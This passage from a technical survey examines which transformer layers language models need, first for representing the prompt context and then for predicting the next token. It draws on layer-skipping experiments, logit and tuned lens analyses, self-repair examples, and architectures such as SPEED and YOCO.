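where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later positions. The score rises if the effects move towards higher layers. They used 20 problems for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty in either set.

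### Erasing one token's state

Skipping a layer leaves a token's earlier content in place. Csordás and colleagues also removed that content by replacing one token's state at one layer with the average state at that layer over GSM8K texts. They left the other tokens unchanged at that layer and measured the largest change in the probabilities at the answer tokens. This is like a mean fill for a single token, except that the higher layers process the average state as usual.

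When Llama 3.1 8B was given an arithmetic problem, erasing any of the tokens affected the answer up to about the middle layer and had little effect in later layers. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but erasing tokens in the second half of the layers again changed little. The 70-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, while the Qwen 3 models used the tokens' states in more of their layers.

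These plots show individual prompts, so the exact layers may not apply to other texts. Erasing one token at a time also leaves any copies of its information in other tokens, so erasing all the tokens at once might do harm even if erasing each one separately does not.

### Skipping the deepest layers for the whole prompt

He and colleagues removed many layers at once from the processing of the context. They first used their gate method to estimate each layer's importance during prefill, with text instructions for Llama-3.1-8B and instructions about images for Qwen3-VL-8B. The estimates were moderate in the first layers, declined through the middle layers, and were close to zero in the last layers. The top layer's estimate is always zero, but the decline began well below that layer.

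They then skipped the last 10 of Llama's 32 layers and the last third of the layers in two other models, using the identity fill for every prompt token except the last. The table gives the scores before and after. MultiFieldQA asks questions about a long document, and TextVQA asks about words that appear in images.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.33 → 67.43 | 74.95 → 75.05 | 71.46 → 71.37 |
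| GSM8K | 79.68 → 77.26 | 81.50 → 80.21 | 73.62 → 73.16 |
| HumanEval | 68.29 → 64.63 | 92.07 → 89.63 | 82.32 → 81.10 |
| MultiFieldQA | 54.57 → 52.88 | 53.53 → 52.34 | 55.90 → 57.33 |
| HotpotQA | 55.66 → 53.48 | 65.49 → 63.13 | 59.62 → 59.11 |
| TextVQA | not tested | 82.24 → 80.73 | 67.02 → 63.71 |

The largest drop was 3.66 points, or only 6 of the 164 problems, for Llama on HumanEval. Gemma's scores barely fell except on TextVQA, where it lost 3.31 points. This may be an early sign that copying exact details needs more depth than the other tasks, although Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 1.51 points on TextVQA.

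He and colleagues also varied the number of layers they skipped in Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Share of layers skipped for the prompt | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.50 | 65.49 |
| 20% | 83.09 | 65.46 |
| 25% | 82.34 | 65.81 |
| 33% | 80.21 | 63.13 |
| 40% | 80.82 | 61.69 |
| 50% | 78.54 | 34.69 |
| 60% | 38.51 | 5.45 |

They suggest that skipping a few layers may filter out noise, since GSM8K accuracy rose at 20% and 25%. But with 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

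At 50%, the model kept 96% of its GSM8K accuracy but only 53% of its HotpotQA score. GSM8K problems are short, and a written solution usually repeats the important numbers early on. Because generated tokens run through every layer, later steps can attend to fully processed copies of those numbers. HotpotQA answers are only a few words long, so the model has to get almost all its information from prompt tokens that skipped the deep layers. GSM8K is therefore a weak test of how many layers are needed to represent the context.

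It also matters which third of the layers the prompt skips. Skipping the first third reduced GSM8K accuracy to 0.15 and HotpotQA to 0.00, while skipping every third layer left them at 56.48 and 6.81. At least some lower layers are necessary, but the result for the first third doesn't show that all of them are, because the prompt tokens entered layer 13 as bare embeddings. In Lad and colleagues' whole-model tests, deleting the first layer alone made the predictions useless. To find out how much the other lower layers matter, an experimenter could keep the first layer and skip a short block at different depths.

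### Retrieving distant facts

None of these benchmarks directly tests whether a model can copy a detail from far back in a long text. Johnston and Smith ran such a test on He and colleagues' published configuration. They also tested the identity fill and the linear map with fewer layers intact, but in those runs the last 4,096 prompt tokens went through every layer, instead of only the last token. The table shows the percentage of hidden facts the models found in prompts of 8K to 32K tokens, counting only prompts in which all the facts were more than 4,096 tokens from the end.

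| Model | Layers that ran on the whole prompt | Identity fill | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (intact: 99.8%) | 12 of 32 | 11.6% | 60.7% |
| | 16 of 32 | 83.6% | 96.1% |
| | 20 of 32 | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| | 22 of 32 (He and colleagues) | 94.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B (intact: 98.7%) | 13 of 36 | 44.0% | 93.7% |
| | 22 of 36 | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| | 24 of 36 (He and colleagues) | 98.7% | not tested |
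| Qwen3.5-9B (intact: 99.8%) | 12 of 32 | 80.4% | 83.6% |
| | 22 of 32 (He and colleagues) | 100.0% | not tested |

The configuration from He et al. passed this test in both Qwen models. In Llama, it missed about 6% of the facts, compared with 0.2% for the intact model. The fill probably causes most of these errors, since the linear map missed only 1.3% with two fewer layers intact. However, in the linear map test, the last 4,096 prompt tokens also went through every layer.

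Retrieval fell much more when the context ran through fewer layers. With the identity fill, Llama missed one fact in six when half its layers were intact and almost nine in ten when 12 were. Copying distant details therefore needs more layers than GSM8K scores suggest, at least with this fill. It may need about as many as HotpotQA, where the score also collapsed at around half depth, but the two results come from different models.

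The type of fact also matters. With the identity fill and 13 layers intact, Qwen3-8B found a single hidden number in 84% of 32K-token prompts, but when the prompt contained four numbers with different keys, it gave the right one in only 24%. With the linear map, it succeeded in 100% of the single-number prompts and 90% of the four-number prompts. Each percentage comes from only about 20 prompts, and the surrounding text also differs between the tasks, but the gap between the fills is large.

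The linear map uses only each token's own state after layer 13, so its success suggests that this state already contains most of the information needed to find the right number. The identity fill fails because it leaves this information in a form that the upper layers can't use.

### Losses that the benchmarks miss

Johnston and Smith also found that, in He and colleagues' configuration, loss on key tokens rose by 0.275 nats in Llama, 0.255 in Qwen3-8B and 0.235 in Qwen3.5-9B. An increase of 0.25 nats makes the correct token 22% less probable. The selection of key tokens probably inflates these figures somewhat.

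In Llama, the added loss on novel tokens was even larger, at 0.373 nats, which raises perplexity by 45%. It was 0.044 nats in Qwen3-8B and 0.016 in Qwen3.5-9B. Most of Llama's added loss again seems to come from the fill, since the linear map added only 0.030 nats with 20 layers intact and 4,096 exact tokens.

Other long-context tests also gave worse results than He and colleagues' benchmarks. HotpotQA and MultiFieldQA, on which Llama lost about two points each, come from the LongBench collection. Johnston and Smith ran the same configuration on eight LongBench tasks with 50 questions each, and the average score fell from 49.7 to 42.8. The choice of tasks may explain the larger drop, for which Johnston and Smith give no confidence interval.

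Qwen3-8B's average score on eight RULER tasks fell from 91.8 to 86.3, although the model found as many distant facts as before. Four of the tasks require finding hidden facts, and the others include finding the most common words and following a chain of variable assignments. If the average on the four fact-finding tasks also stayed the same, scores on the other four fell by about 11 points on average. Combining information from many places may therefore need more depth than copying one fact.

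### A few tokens need more depth than the rest

All these experiments skip the same layers for every token in the chosen part of the context, but some tokens need the upper layers much more than others. Johnston and Smith took the identity fill with 12 layers intact and ran every layer for the 10% of Llama's prompt tokens that received the most attention, which raised the retrieval score from 11.6% to 98.3%. The other tokens outside the exact tail still skipped 20 layers.

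The selection works partly because it uses the question. Choosing the tokens without the question gave a score of only 51.3%. If the question isn't known in advance, an experimenter can't easily tell which tokens need the extra layers, and a cache that works for one question may fail on another.

Qwen3-8B did not follow this pattern. Running the selected tokens in full raised the identity fill's score only from 44.0% to 63.4%, and it lowered the linear map's score from 93.7% to 89.9%. Running the same number of randomly chosen tokens in full left the linear map's score almost unchanged, at 93.8%. Johnston and Smith have no tested explanation, but the upper layers of this model may work poorly with a mixture of exact and filled tokens when the exact ones are those the question attends to most.

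### Why the upper layers matter less for the context

The order of the layers is part of the explanation. A layer's output at one token can affect later tokens only through the layers above it. In a 32-layer model, layer 8 has 24 layers above it, but layer 30 has only 2. Even if every layer's output were equally useful, the output of the upper layers would have fewer ways to reach later tokens.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper layers mainly refine the prediction of the next token. Later tokens rarely need the prediction made at a prompt token, since they can attend to the actual next token.

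Later tokens still attend to the prompt in the upper layers, as the failure without a fill suggests, but most of the computation that produces the information they use happens in the lower layers.

The explanation doesn't predict an exact cut-off. Training also rewards additions that help later predictions, so a model can learn to use some upper layers for the context. GPT-Neo needed the translation examples up to about layer 25, while Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers, needed them only up to about layer 16. Sia and colleagues could not explain such differences by model size or architecture.

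The cut-off also depends on the task and on how much damage the experimenter accepts. With a limit of four points, Qwen3-VL-8B could skip half its layers on GSM8K but only 40% on HotpotQA. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found that the cut-off varied by task within the same model. In some models, the fill matters just as much. If the limit is 0.1 nats on novel tokens, Llama-3.1-8B can skip the top half of its layers for distant text with the linear map, but it can't skip even the last 12 with the identity fill. In Qwen3.5-9B, both fills stay within this limit even when only 8 of the 32 layers run on the distant text.

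## Layers needed to predict the next token

The layers near the top are very important for predicting the next token, even though they matter least for representing the context. Most of the evidence is indirect, because few experiments skip layers only at the predicting position.

### Gate scores during decode

He and colleagues used their gate method to score each layer's importance during decode in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The scores were moderate in the first few layers and rose with depth. In the final layers they were often too high to fit on the plot. Most layers also scored much higher in decode than in prefill.

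The decode gate scores reflect both context representation and prediction, because each generated token becomes context for later ones. The top layer's score reflects only prediction, because nothing that layer adds can reach later tokens. This is probably almost true of the layers just below it, since their prefill scores were close to zero. The steep rise in the final layers is therefore good evidence about prediction, but the scores of lower layers are harder to divide between the two functions.

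The size of the final scores needs some caution. The gradient for a gate is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g_l}=\sum_t\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial \hat h_t^l}\cdot a_t^l+\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_t^l}\cdot m_t^l\right),$$

so a layer that adds long vectors tends to get a high score. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the layers' additions shrink sharply relative to the residual stream around the middle, then grow again in the last few layers. Large additions at the end may change the model's confidence more than its choice of token. The scores also extrapolate from tiny changes to the gates, so a score ten times as high doesn't mean ten times the added loss.

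Not every deep layer seems critical for decode. Zhang and colleagues removed five of the 32 layers from Llama-3.1-8B by deleting layers 24 to 26 (counting from 0) and merging layers 22 with 23 and 27 with 28. They left the last three layers intact. When they pruned 15.3% of the instruction-tuned version, its HumanEval score fell only from 68.95 to 66.99. This isn't a pure ablation, because they trained the merged layers and could keep some of the removed ones for prefill, but it suggests that only the last few layers are extremely important for decode.

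### Important but independent layers

Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B. When they skipped a layer at every position, the output probabilities changed about as much for layers in the second half as for layers in the first half. Skipping a late layer only at earlier positions had much less effect on later predictions. Most of the effect of skipping a late layer everywhere must therefore come from skipping it at the predicting position, either alone or in combination with skipping it at earlier positions.

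This doesn't necessarily conflict with the gate scores, which rise with depth, because the two measures are very different. The gate scores use the loss over the whole response, whereas Csordás and colleagues used the largest change in probabilities at any single token, which has an upper limit. If skipping either of two layers completely changes the prediction at one token, both layers score near the maximum, even if skipping one of them also ruins a hundred other predictions.

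In the same runs, Csordás and colleagues also measured how much skipping each layer changed what every higher layer added, this time including changes at the current token. Skipping an early layer changed the additions of many higher layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them only slightly, although it still changed the output. They call these late computations "important, but independent".

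Suppose layers 20 and 25 both help the model predict "Berlin" rather than "Bonn", so skipping layer 20 makes the prediction worse. If layer 20 retrieves the name of the capital and layer 25 uses it to raise the score for "Berlin", skipping layer 20 also changes what layer 25 adds to the state. If both layers instead raise the score using information that is already in the state, skipping layer 20 removes only that layer's contribution, and layer 25 adds the same thing as before.

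Removing two layers together can raise the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each separately, even if the layers add to the log-odds independently. If each of the two layers adds 3 to the log-odds of "Berlin", and the total with both present is 4, the loss in a choice between the two cities is 0.02 nats with both layers, 0.31 without one of them and 2.13 without either. Removing both therefore raises the loss by 2.11 nats, while the two separate increases sum to 0.59. Su and colleagues' finding that removing neighbouring layers together has a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals is thus compatible with independent late layers.

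The low dependence may also have a geometric cause. In the second half of the model, each layer's addition is small compared with the residual stream. If a state has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, skipping the layer turns the state by only about 3 degrees. The next layer then receives almost the same input, regardless of what the skipped layer computed.

A few layers do depend directly on particular lower ones. In another test, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's addition from the input of a single higher layer, without passing the change on to later layers. Only a few pairs of layers showed strong effects, and the two layers in a pair weren't always close together.

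An earlier paper, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), also found that ablating one layer usually affects only a few of the layers above it. But when an attention layer was ablated, another layer sometimes compensated. Skipping a layer can therefore have little effect even when the layer normally contributes a lot. For example, if the missing layer normally adds 3 to the log-odds and another layer then adds 2 more than usual, the log-odds fall by only 1.

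### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post, turns the state after a middle layer $l$ directly into a prediction:

$$p_i^{(l)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^l)\,W_{\mathrm{out}}\big).$$

At the top layer, the lens gives the model's actual prediction. At a lower layer $l$, it gives the prediction the model would make if the current position skipped all layers above $l$ while earlier positions ran normally. This is exactly the prediction-side ablation of the block from $l+1$ to the top layer $L$, so the lens's loss at layer $l$ is $J_{01}$ for that block. One pass of the intact model gives this loss for every $l$.

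Csordás and colleagues compared the lens's prediction at each layer of Llama 3.1 70B with the model's final prediction. From about the middle of the network, the KL divergence between the two predictions fell and the overlap between their five most likely tokens rose sharply. Skipping a layer at earlier positions also stops having much effect on later tokens at about this depth, which fits the researchers' view that the upper layers mainly refine the prediction.

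Smaller models show a similar pattern. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) applied the lens to GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The correct next token appeared around the middle layers, and later layers raised its probability.

The lens can make the upper layers seem more necessary than they are. Training fits the output matrix to states from the top layer, so a middle state may contain the right answer in a form that the matrix can't use. The tuned lens reduces this problem by fitting a linear map for each layer:

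$$p_i^{(l)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_i^l+b_l)\,W_{\mathrm{out}}\big).$$

Training sets $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence from the final prediction, so choosing between the logit lens and the tuned lens involves the same trade-off as choosing between the identity fill and the linear map on the context side.

### An early correct token

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four models, the newest being Llama-3-8B, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. These ten tokens make up about a quarter of the text, so they are good guesses when the model has little information about the context. Across the models, later layers replaced about 60% to 80% of the early top predictions.

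A tuned lens might favour common tokens because it sees them often in training. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a version in which the most common token contributed to the updates 1,000 times less often. That token still appeared very often among the predictions from early layers.

They also recorded the first layer at which the model's final prediction became the top token. The table gives approximate averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers. For factual answers, they used only cases the model got right.

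| Predicted token | First layer at which it was the top token |
|---|---|
| determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| noun, verb or adjective | close to 20 |
| one-token factual answer | 15 |
| first token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| second token of that answer | 20 |
| third token of that answer | 12 |

The model could not necessarily stop at layer 5 when the next word is "the". Gupta and colleagues already knew the model's final prediction when they looked for it in the lower layers. The same top token at layer 5 may be correct in one sentence and wrong in another, and the remaining layers determine whether it stays the top prediction.

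Even when the top token stays the same, its probability can change a lot. If "Berlin" is the top token with a probability of 0.2 at layer 16 and 0.9 at the final layer, stopping at layer 16 adds 1.50 nats to the loss. The probability can also fall. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token, so a middle layer may assign the right token too high a probability.

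Training a model to stop early doesn't entirely prevent the drop in accuracy from skipping later layers. *LayerSkip* (2024) trained models to predict from lower layers by dropping layers at random and adding a loss for early exits. Generating text this way was faster but still less accurate than using the full model.

Lower layers may help predict the next token even when the logit lens gives poor predictions from them. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked in the middle ones, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. Later layers may need this information even though the output matrix can't yet turn it into the right token.

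### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined such results with their layer deletions into a hypothesis of four stages, which they proposed in 2024 and later revised.

| Stage | Approximate position | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | combines nearby tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | up to about the middle | builds information about meaning |
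| Prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turns this information into likely next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | last layers | suppresses unlikely tokens and adjusts confidence |

Some of the evidence for the last two stages comes from individual units in the MLPs, called neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Across 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the middle layers and were most common about 85% of the way through the model. In the last layers, they became rarer and suppression neurons outnumbered them.

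The divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the model's final prediction fell fastest in the layers where the number of prediction neurons rose. To test whether neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes that used several prediction neurons did better than probes that used one, and better than the model's own average accuracy.

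In a more direct test, they ran each layer in a block of five twice. Repeating layers in the second half of the model made the final predictions less spread out, and repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. This supports the idea that late layers sharpen the prediction. Less spread-out predictions alone would be weak evidence, since a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

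None of these tests skips the proposed stages only at the predicting position. The neuron counts are also partly circular as evidence about depth, because the researchers define both types of neuron by their effect through the output matrix. This makes them more likely to find such neurons in layers whose outputs are already in a form the matrix can use.

Later results support the broad division better than the exact stages. The change that Csordás and colleagues found in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B is consistent with the start of prediction ensembling, and the very high decode scores in the last layers are consistent with an important final stage. But Gupta and colleagues found that common function words often become the top token around layer 5, long before the third stage should begin. Lad and colleagues allow for this because they describe average patterns and say that stages can overlap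 within a layer and individual tokens may follow different paths.

Lad and colleagues found that attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth, which they interpret as a shift away from combining local context. Csordás and colleagues also question this part of the evidence for the early stages, because the higher layers might simply attend to more distant tokens or to more tokens.

### Skipping layers only at the predicting position

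The logit lens only shows the effect of skipping blocks that extend to the top layer. No published study seems to have measured the added loss from skipping a middle block only at the predicting position, though several experiments come close.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probe and Skip*, turned off attention from a chosen layer upwards while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed the prompt. In the deep layers, turning it off for every token except the last had little effect on accuracy, but turning it off for the last token too lowered accuracy considerably. At the first generated token, the first ablation is context-side and the second is whole-model, so the difference between them is the effect of ablating the prediction side alone plus the interaction between the context-side and prediction-side ablations.

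The result agrees with the large drop on HotpotQA when He and colleagues also skipped the last third of the layers at the last prompt token. It also shows that the prediction needs attention in those layers. The deep layers therefore still bring in information from the context, in addition to refining a prediction from information the last token already has. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results suggest that this depends on the task, because turning off attention in the top layers did little harm to answers about capitals but ruined arithmetic.

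*S3D* (2024), a method for faster generation, is closer to the strict design. It drafts several tokens at once by running only the lower and top layers, while attention in those layers uses the earlier tokens' states from the full model. The full model then checks the draft. But *S3D* trains those layers for drafting and measures how many drafted tokens the full model accepts, so its results don't show how much the original model's loss would rise without the skipped layers.

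Gupta and colleagues replaced only the state at the predicting position while Pythia-6.9B was answering an MMLU question. The new state came from the same layer, at the predicting position of a question about whether a text was positive or negative. When they replaced the state in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. Beyond a transition layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The upper layers can thus recover the set of possible answers from the context when the state is replaced early enough, but not later.

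### Early layers

Both jobs need the early layers, which had moderate gate scores in prefill as well as in decode.

Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. Without that step, later tokens that attend to the last piece may get information about only part of the word. The model may also predict the next token less accurately at the last piece, because it has less information about which word it is continuing.

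Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which would explain why deleting it ruins the predictions. But they deleted it at every position, so we can't tell how much of the damage is to representing the context and how much is to predicting the next token.

The test with swapped states suggests that some of what the early layers compute at the predicting position is replaceable. With a state inserted from a different question, the model could still narrow its answer to the four letters. However, the inserted state had also passed through the early layers, and the result doesn't show that the model can choose the correct letter. A clearer test would keep the first layer and skip a short block above it, as suggested for the context, but only at the predicting position.

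## From a measured loss to a claim of necessity

Suppose a researcher skips eight layers and the loss rises by 1.2 nats. This trained model predicts worse without them, but the task may not require what they compute. The layers above the gap were trained only on states that had passed through all eight, so part of the increase may come from how they respond to unfamiliar input. With the linear map in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correcting only the length of the keys removed half of the added loss.

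If the loss hardly rises, the eight layers may still do important computation. Other layers may do the same computation, or a later layer may start doing it once the eight are removed.

### Redundant layers and self-repair

A two-layer model is enough to show the problem. Suppose the model has to choose between "Berlin" and "Bonn", and let $z$ be the log-odds of "Berlin", which start at 0. The lower layer adds 4. The upper layer adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(4-z)$, which raises $z$ to 4 if it is below 4 and otherwise adds nothing.

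| Layers present | Lower layer adds | Upper layer adds | Log-odds of "Berlin" | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.02 |
| lower only | 4 | | 4 | 0.02 |
| upper only | | 4 | 4 | 0.02 |
| neither | | | 0 | 0.69 |

Removing either layer alone adds no loss, so a researcher who tests one layer at a time would call both unnecessary. Removing both makes the model's predictions no better than guessing, which shows that the model needs at least one of the two.

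In the earlier example of two independent late layers, removing either layer lowered the log-odds, so measuring them would show what each layer contributes. That doesn't work here, because the log-odds stay at 4.

The upper layer adds more when the lower one is missing. Researchers call this self-repair, and *The Hydra Effect* by McGrath and colleagues reports this kind of compensation. An experimenter can test for it by removing the lower layer while holding the upper layer's addition at its value in the intact run. In this model, the log-odds then fall from 4 to 0, so the lower layer's direct contribution is 4. If the upper layer's addition can change, the log-odds stay at 4 because the upper layer makes up for the entire loss.

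Normalisation can produce a similar effect even if no later layer changes what it computes. Suppose the state before the final Norm has a component of 6 in the direction that favours "Berlin" and 8 in other directions, for a total length of 10. Norm rescales the state to a fixed length, so the score for "Berlin" is proportional to $6/10=0.60$. Removing a layer that contributed 3 of the 6 leaves a state of length 8.54 and lowers the score to $3/8.54=0.35$. With the original scaling, the score would have fallen to 0.30, so rescaling makes the measured drop about a sixth smaller.

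A block's two roles can also be redundant with each other. In "The capital of Germany is", the same layers might retrieve the capital either at "Germany" or at "is". If only the earlier tokens skip these layers, the model can still retrieve "Berlin" at "is". If only "is" skips them, that token can attend to what the layers added at "Germany". Both $J_{10}$ and $J_{01}$ would then be close to the intact loss, while $J_{11}$, where all the tokens skip the layers, would be much higher. Two small increases in loss therefore don't show that a block is unnecessary, and detecting the redundancy requires measuring $J_{11}$ too.

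### What a trained model uses and what a task requires

A researcher can test whether a task requires certain layers by training a model to work without them. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* did this for the layers that represent the context, with a method called SPEED. Prompt tokens run only through the first $K$ layers, so the layers above hold no keys or values for those tokens. Generated tokens run through every layer, and in the upper layers they attend only to one another.

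The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on 178,502 instruction examples. They trained one model at full depth and others with $K$ set to 16, 20, 24 or 28, using the same data and the same number of updates. For each $K$, they also trained a version that kept the start token, a marker at the beginning of every text, in all layers. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, then the scores by category for the versions with the start token.

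| Layers the prompt runs through | Average without start token | Average with it | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (full depth) | | 51.4 | 57.8 | 46.6 | 74.6 |
| 28 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 | 75.2 |
| 24 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 45.3 | 75.4 |
| 20 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 56.1 | 42.9 | 75.5 |
| 16 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 40.6 | 71.0 |

With 24 layers and the start token, the average was 0.2 points below full depth. With 16 layers and the start token, reasoning fell by 13.8 points and mathematics by 6.0. Without the start token, the two losses were closer to each other, at 12.2 and about 10.5 points. Much of the loss in reasoning came from DROP, whose questions require counting or calculating with details from a passage. With the start token, the DROP score fell from 51.7 to 35.9.

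The start token is a useful control because its state contains no information about the question. Nothing comes before it, so under causal attention its state is the same for every prompt. Keeping it still raised the average at 24 layers by 2.1 points, and that gain can't measure the value of the prompt's content in the upper layers. Without the start token, the first few generated tokens have almost nothing to attend to in those layers, but their attention weights must still add up to 1.

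On PopQA, a set of factual questions, 10.3% of the 24-layer version's answers ended in a repeating loop when the start token was missing. With the start token, none did, and the score rose from 18.3 to 27.2. PopQA alone accounts for 0.8 of the 2.1 points.

The researchers also tested the model trained at full depth after removing the prompt's keys and values from the upper layers. The table compares this with training the model under the same restriction. The first three columns give the percentage of answers that matched exactly, and the last gives the percentage of hidden facts found in long prompts.

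| Version | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full depth | 55.4 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 93.3 |
| cut at layer 28, no training for it | 55.3 | 77.5 | 48.1 | 93.2 |
| cut at layer 24, no training for it | 37.5 | 66.9 | 35.3 | 80.6 |
| cut at layer 24, trained for it | 55.4 | 78.9 | 46.3 | 94.7 |

A model trained at full depth relies on the prompt's keys and values above layer 24, since removing them costs 17.9 points on HotpotQA. But the task doesn't require them, because a model trained without them scores the same. (The trained version keeps the start token. The paper does not specify whether the untrained one does, so that token may account for part of the gap.)

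Even the apparent limit at 16 layers depends on the training. After general instruction tuning, the 16-layer version scored 29.1 on HotpotQA and 37.6 on TriviaQA. The researchers then started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and trained small add-on matrices on HotpotQA questions. With this training, the 16-layer version scored 55.0 and 76.7, compared with 60.8 and 80.5 for the full-depth version. The gap between the 16-layer and full-depth versions on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, shrank from 41 points to 4. The two experiments start from different models, but the sharp drop in the first doesn't establish that question answering needs more than 16 layers for the context.

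SPEED removes both the upper layers' computation on the prompt and the answer's access to the prompt in those layers. When He and colleagues skipped the last 10 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for the prompt but used the identity fill, the HotpotQA score fell by only about 2 points without any training. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ, but it suggests that most of the 17.9-point drop came from losing access to the prompt.

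The generated tokens still need to attend to one another in the upper layers. In a variant with the cut at layer 24, each generated token above the cut could attend only to itself and the start token, and the average fell from 51.2 to 47.2. SPEED therefore doesn't show that attention in the upper layers is unnecessary.

All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter architecture, and the researchers caution that small differences don't prove the versions equivalent.

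### Models pretrained with separate halves

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned to use all its layers on the context. Two designs build the division into pretraining instead. In 2024, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Cache Once*, introduced YOCO, in which the lower half of the layers produces one set of keys and values for the whole upper half:

$$\hat K=\mathrm{Norm}(h^{L/2})\,W_K, \qquad \hat V=\mathrm{Norm}(h^{L/2})\,W_V.$$

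In YOCO, every upper layer computes its own queries but attends to the same $\hat K$ and $\hat V$. An upper layer's output at one token never affects later tokens, so the model can skip the upper half of its layers for every prompt token except the last without changing the output. In an ordinary model, only what the top layer adds at those earlier tokens can be dropped without changing the output. For a prompt of 512,000 tokens, YOCO reduced prefill from 180 seconds to less than 6, partly because its lower layers also use a form of attention that takes less computation.

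The models performed well despite the restriction. Sun and colleagues trained YOCO models and ordinary transformers with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on the same data, and report competitive losses at all these sizes. A 3-billion-parameter YOCO trained on a trillion tokens averaged 63.4% on eight benchmarks, compared with 61.9% and 61.2% for two ordinary models of similar size trained by other groups. Differences in training data may explain that gap, so the comparison on the same data is better evidence.

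DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, applied the idea to a much larger model, whose main network has 552 billion parameters. The lower 20 of its 40 layers form a causal encoder, and the upper 20 form a decoder. For attention to distant text, the decoder's keys and values come from the encoder's last state. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token during prefill and 16 billion during decode.

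In the general form of this design, each decoder layer has its own projection of the encoder's state. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) notes that in the released model, one decoder layer instead computes a global set of keys and values that the other decoder layers reuse.

The separation is also less strict than in YOCO. Each decoder layer attends to a short window of recent tokens as well, using keys and values from its own states. Information that an upper layer adds at one token can therefore reach nearby later tokens directly and more distant ones through several layers. An exact prefill would have to run the decoder on up to the last 20 windows of the prompt. DeepSeek-AI runs it on only one window and reports negligible loss of quality.

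DeepSeek-AI says the encoder-decoder design performs comparably to the baseline. The finished model outperforms its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it is considerably larger and differs in many other ways, so the improvement doesn't show what effect the encoder-decoder division had.

YOCO and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show that a language model can be capable without running most of its context through the upper half of its layers. They don't show that an ordinary model could skip those layers without retraining, because its lower layers may never have learned to compute everything the upper ones need. The upper layers in both designs also still attend to distant text, so the results don't show that those layers can help predict the next token without access to the context.

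### Readable information and used information

Researchers often choose layers by how much information a probe can recover from them. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the states from every layer of several language models as text representations in 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

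This fits the view that the top layers specialise in predicting the next token, but it only shows how well a separate method works on the states. Even if a middle layer's state is best for classifying news articles, the model may still need the layers above it to continue an article.

*Refit the Probe* compared the two kinds of evidence in small models fine-tuned to track the depth of nested brackets. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, a probe recovered the depth most accurately at layer 11 (counting from 0), with 98.8% accuracy. Deleting the direction the probe found lowered task accuracy most at layer 7, by 30.2 points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but deleting the direction there lowered task accuracy by only 0.7 points. The largest drop, 46.3 points, came at layer 19. The largest drops had standard deviations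 of about 20 points across the four training runs of each model, so the exact layers where they occur are uncertain.

Deleting a direction may also leave the information in place. Suppose a state contains the same value twice, $h=(y,y)$, and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0,y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can recover $y$ from the second copy. If the model uses the second copy, its accuracy doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need $y$. If it uses the first copy, its accuracy falls even though the state still contains $y$.

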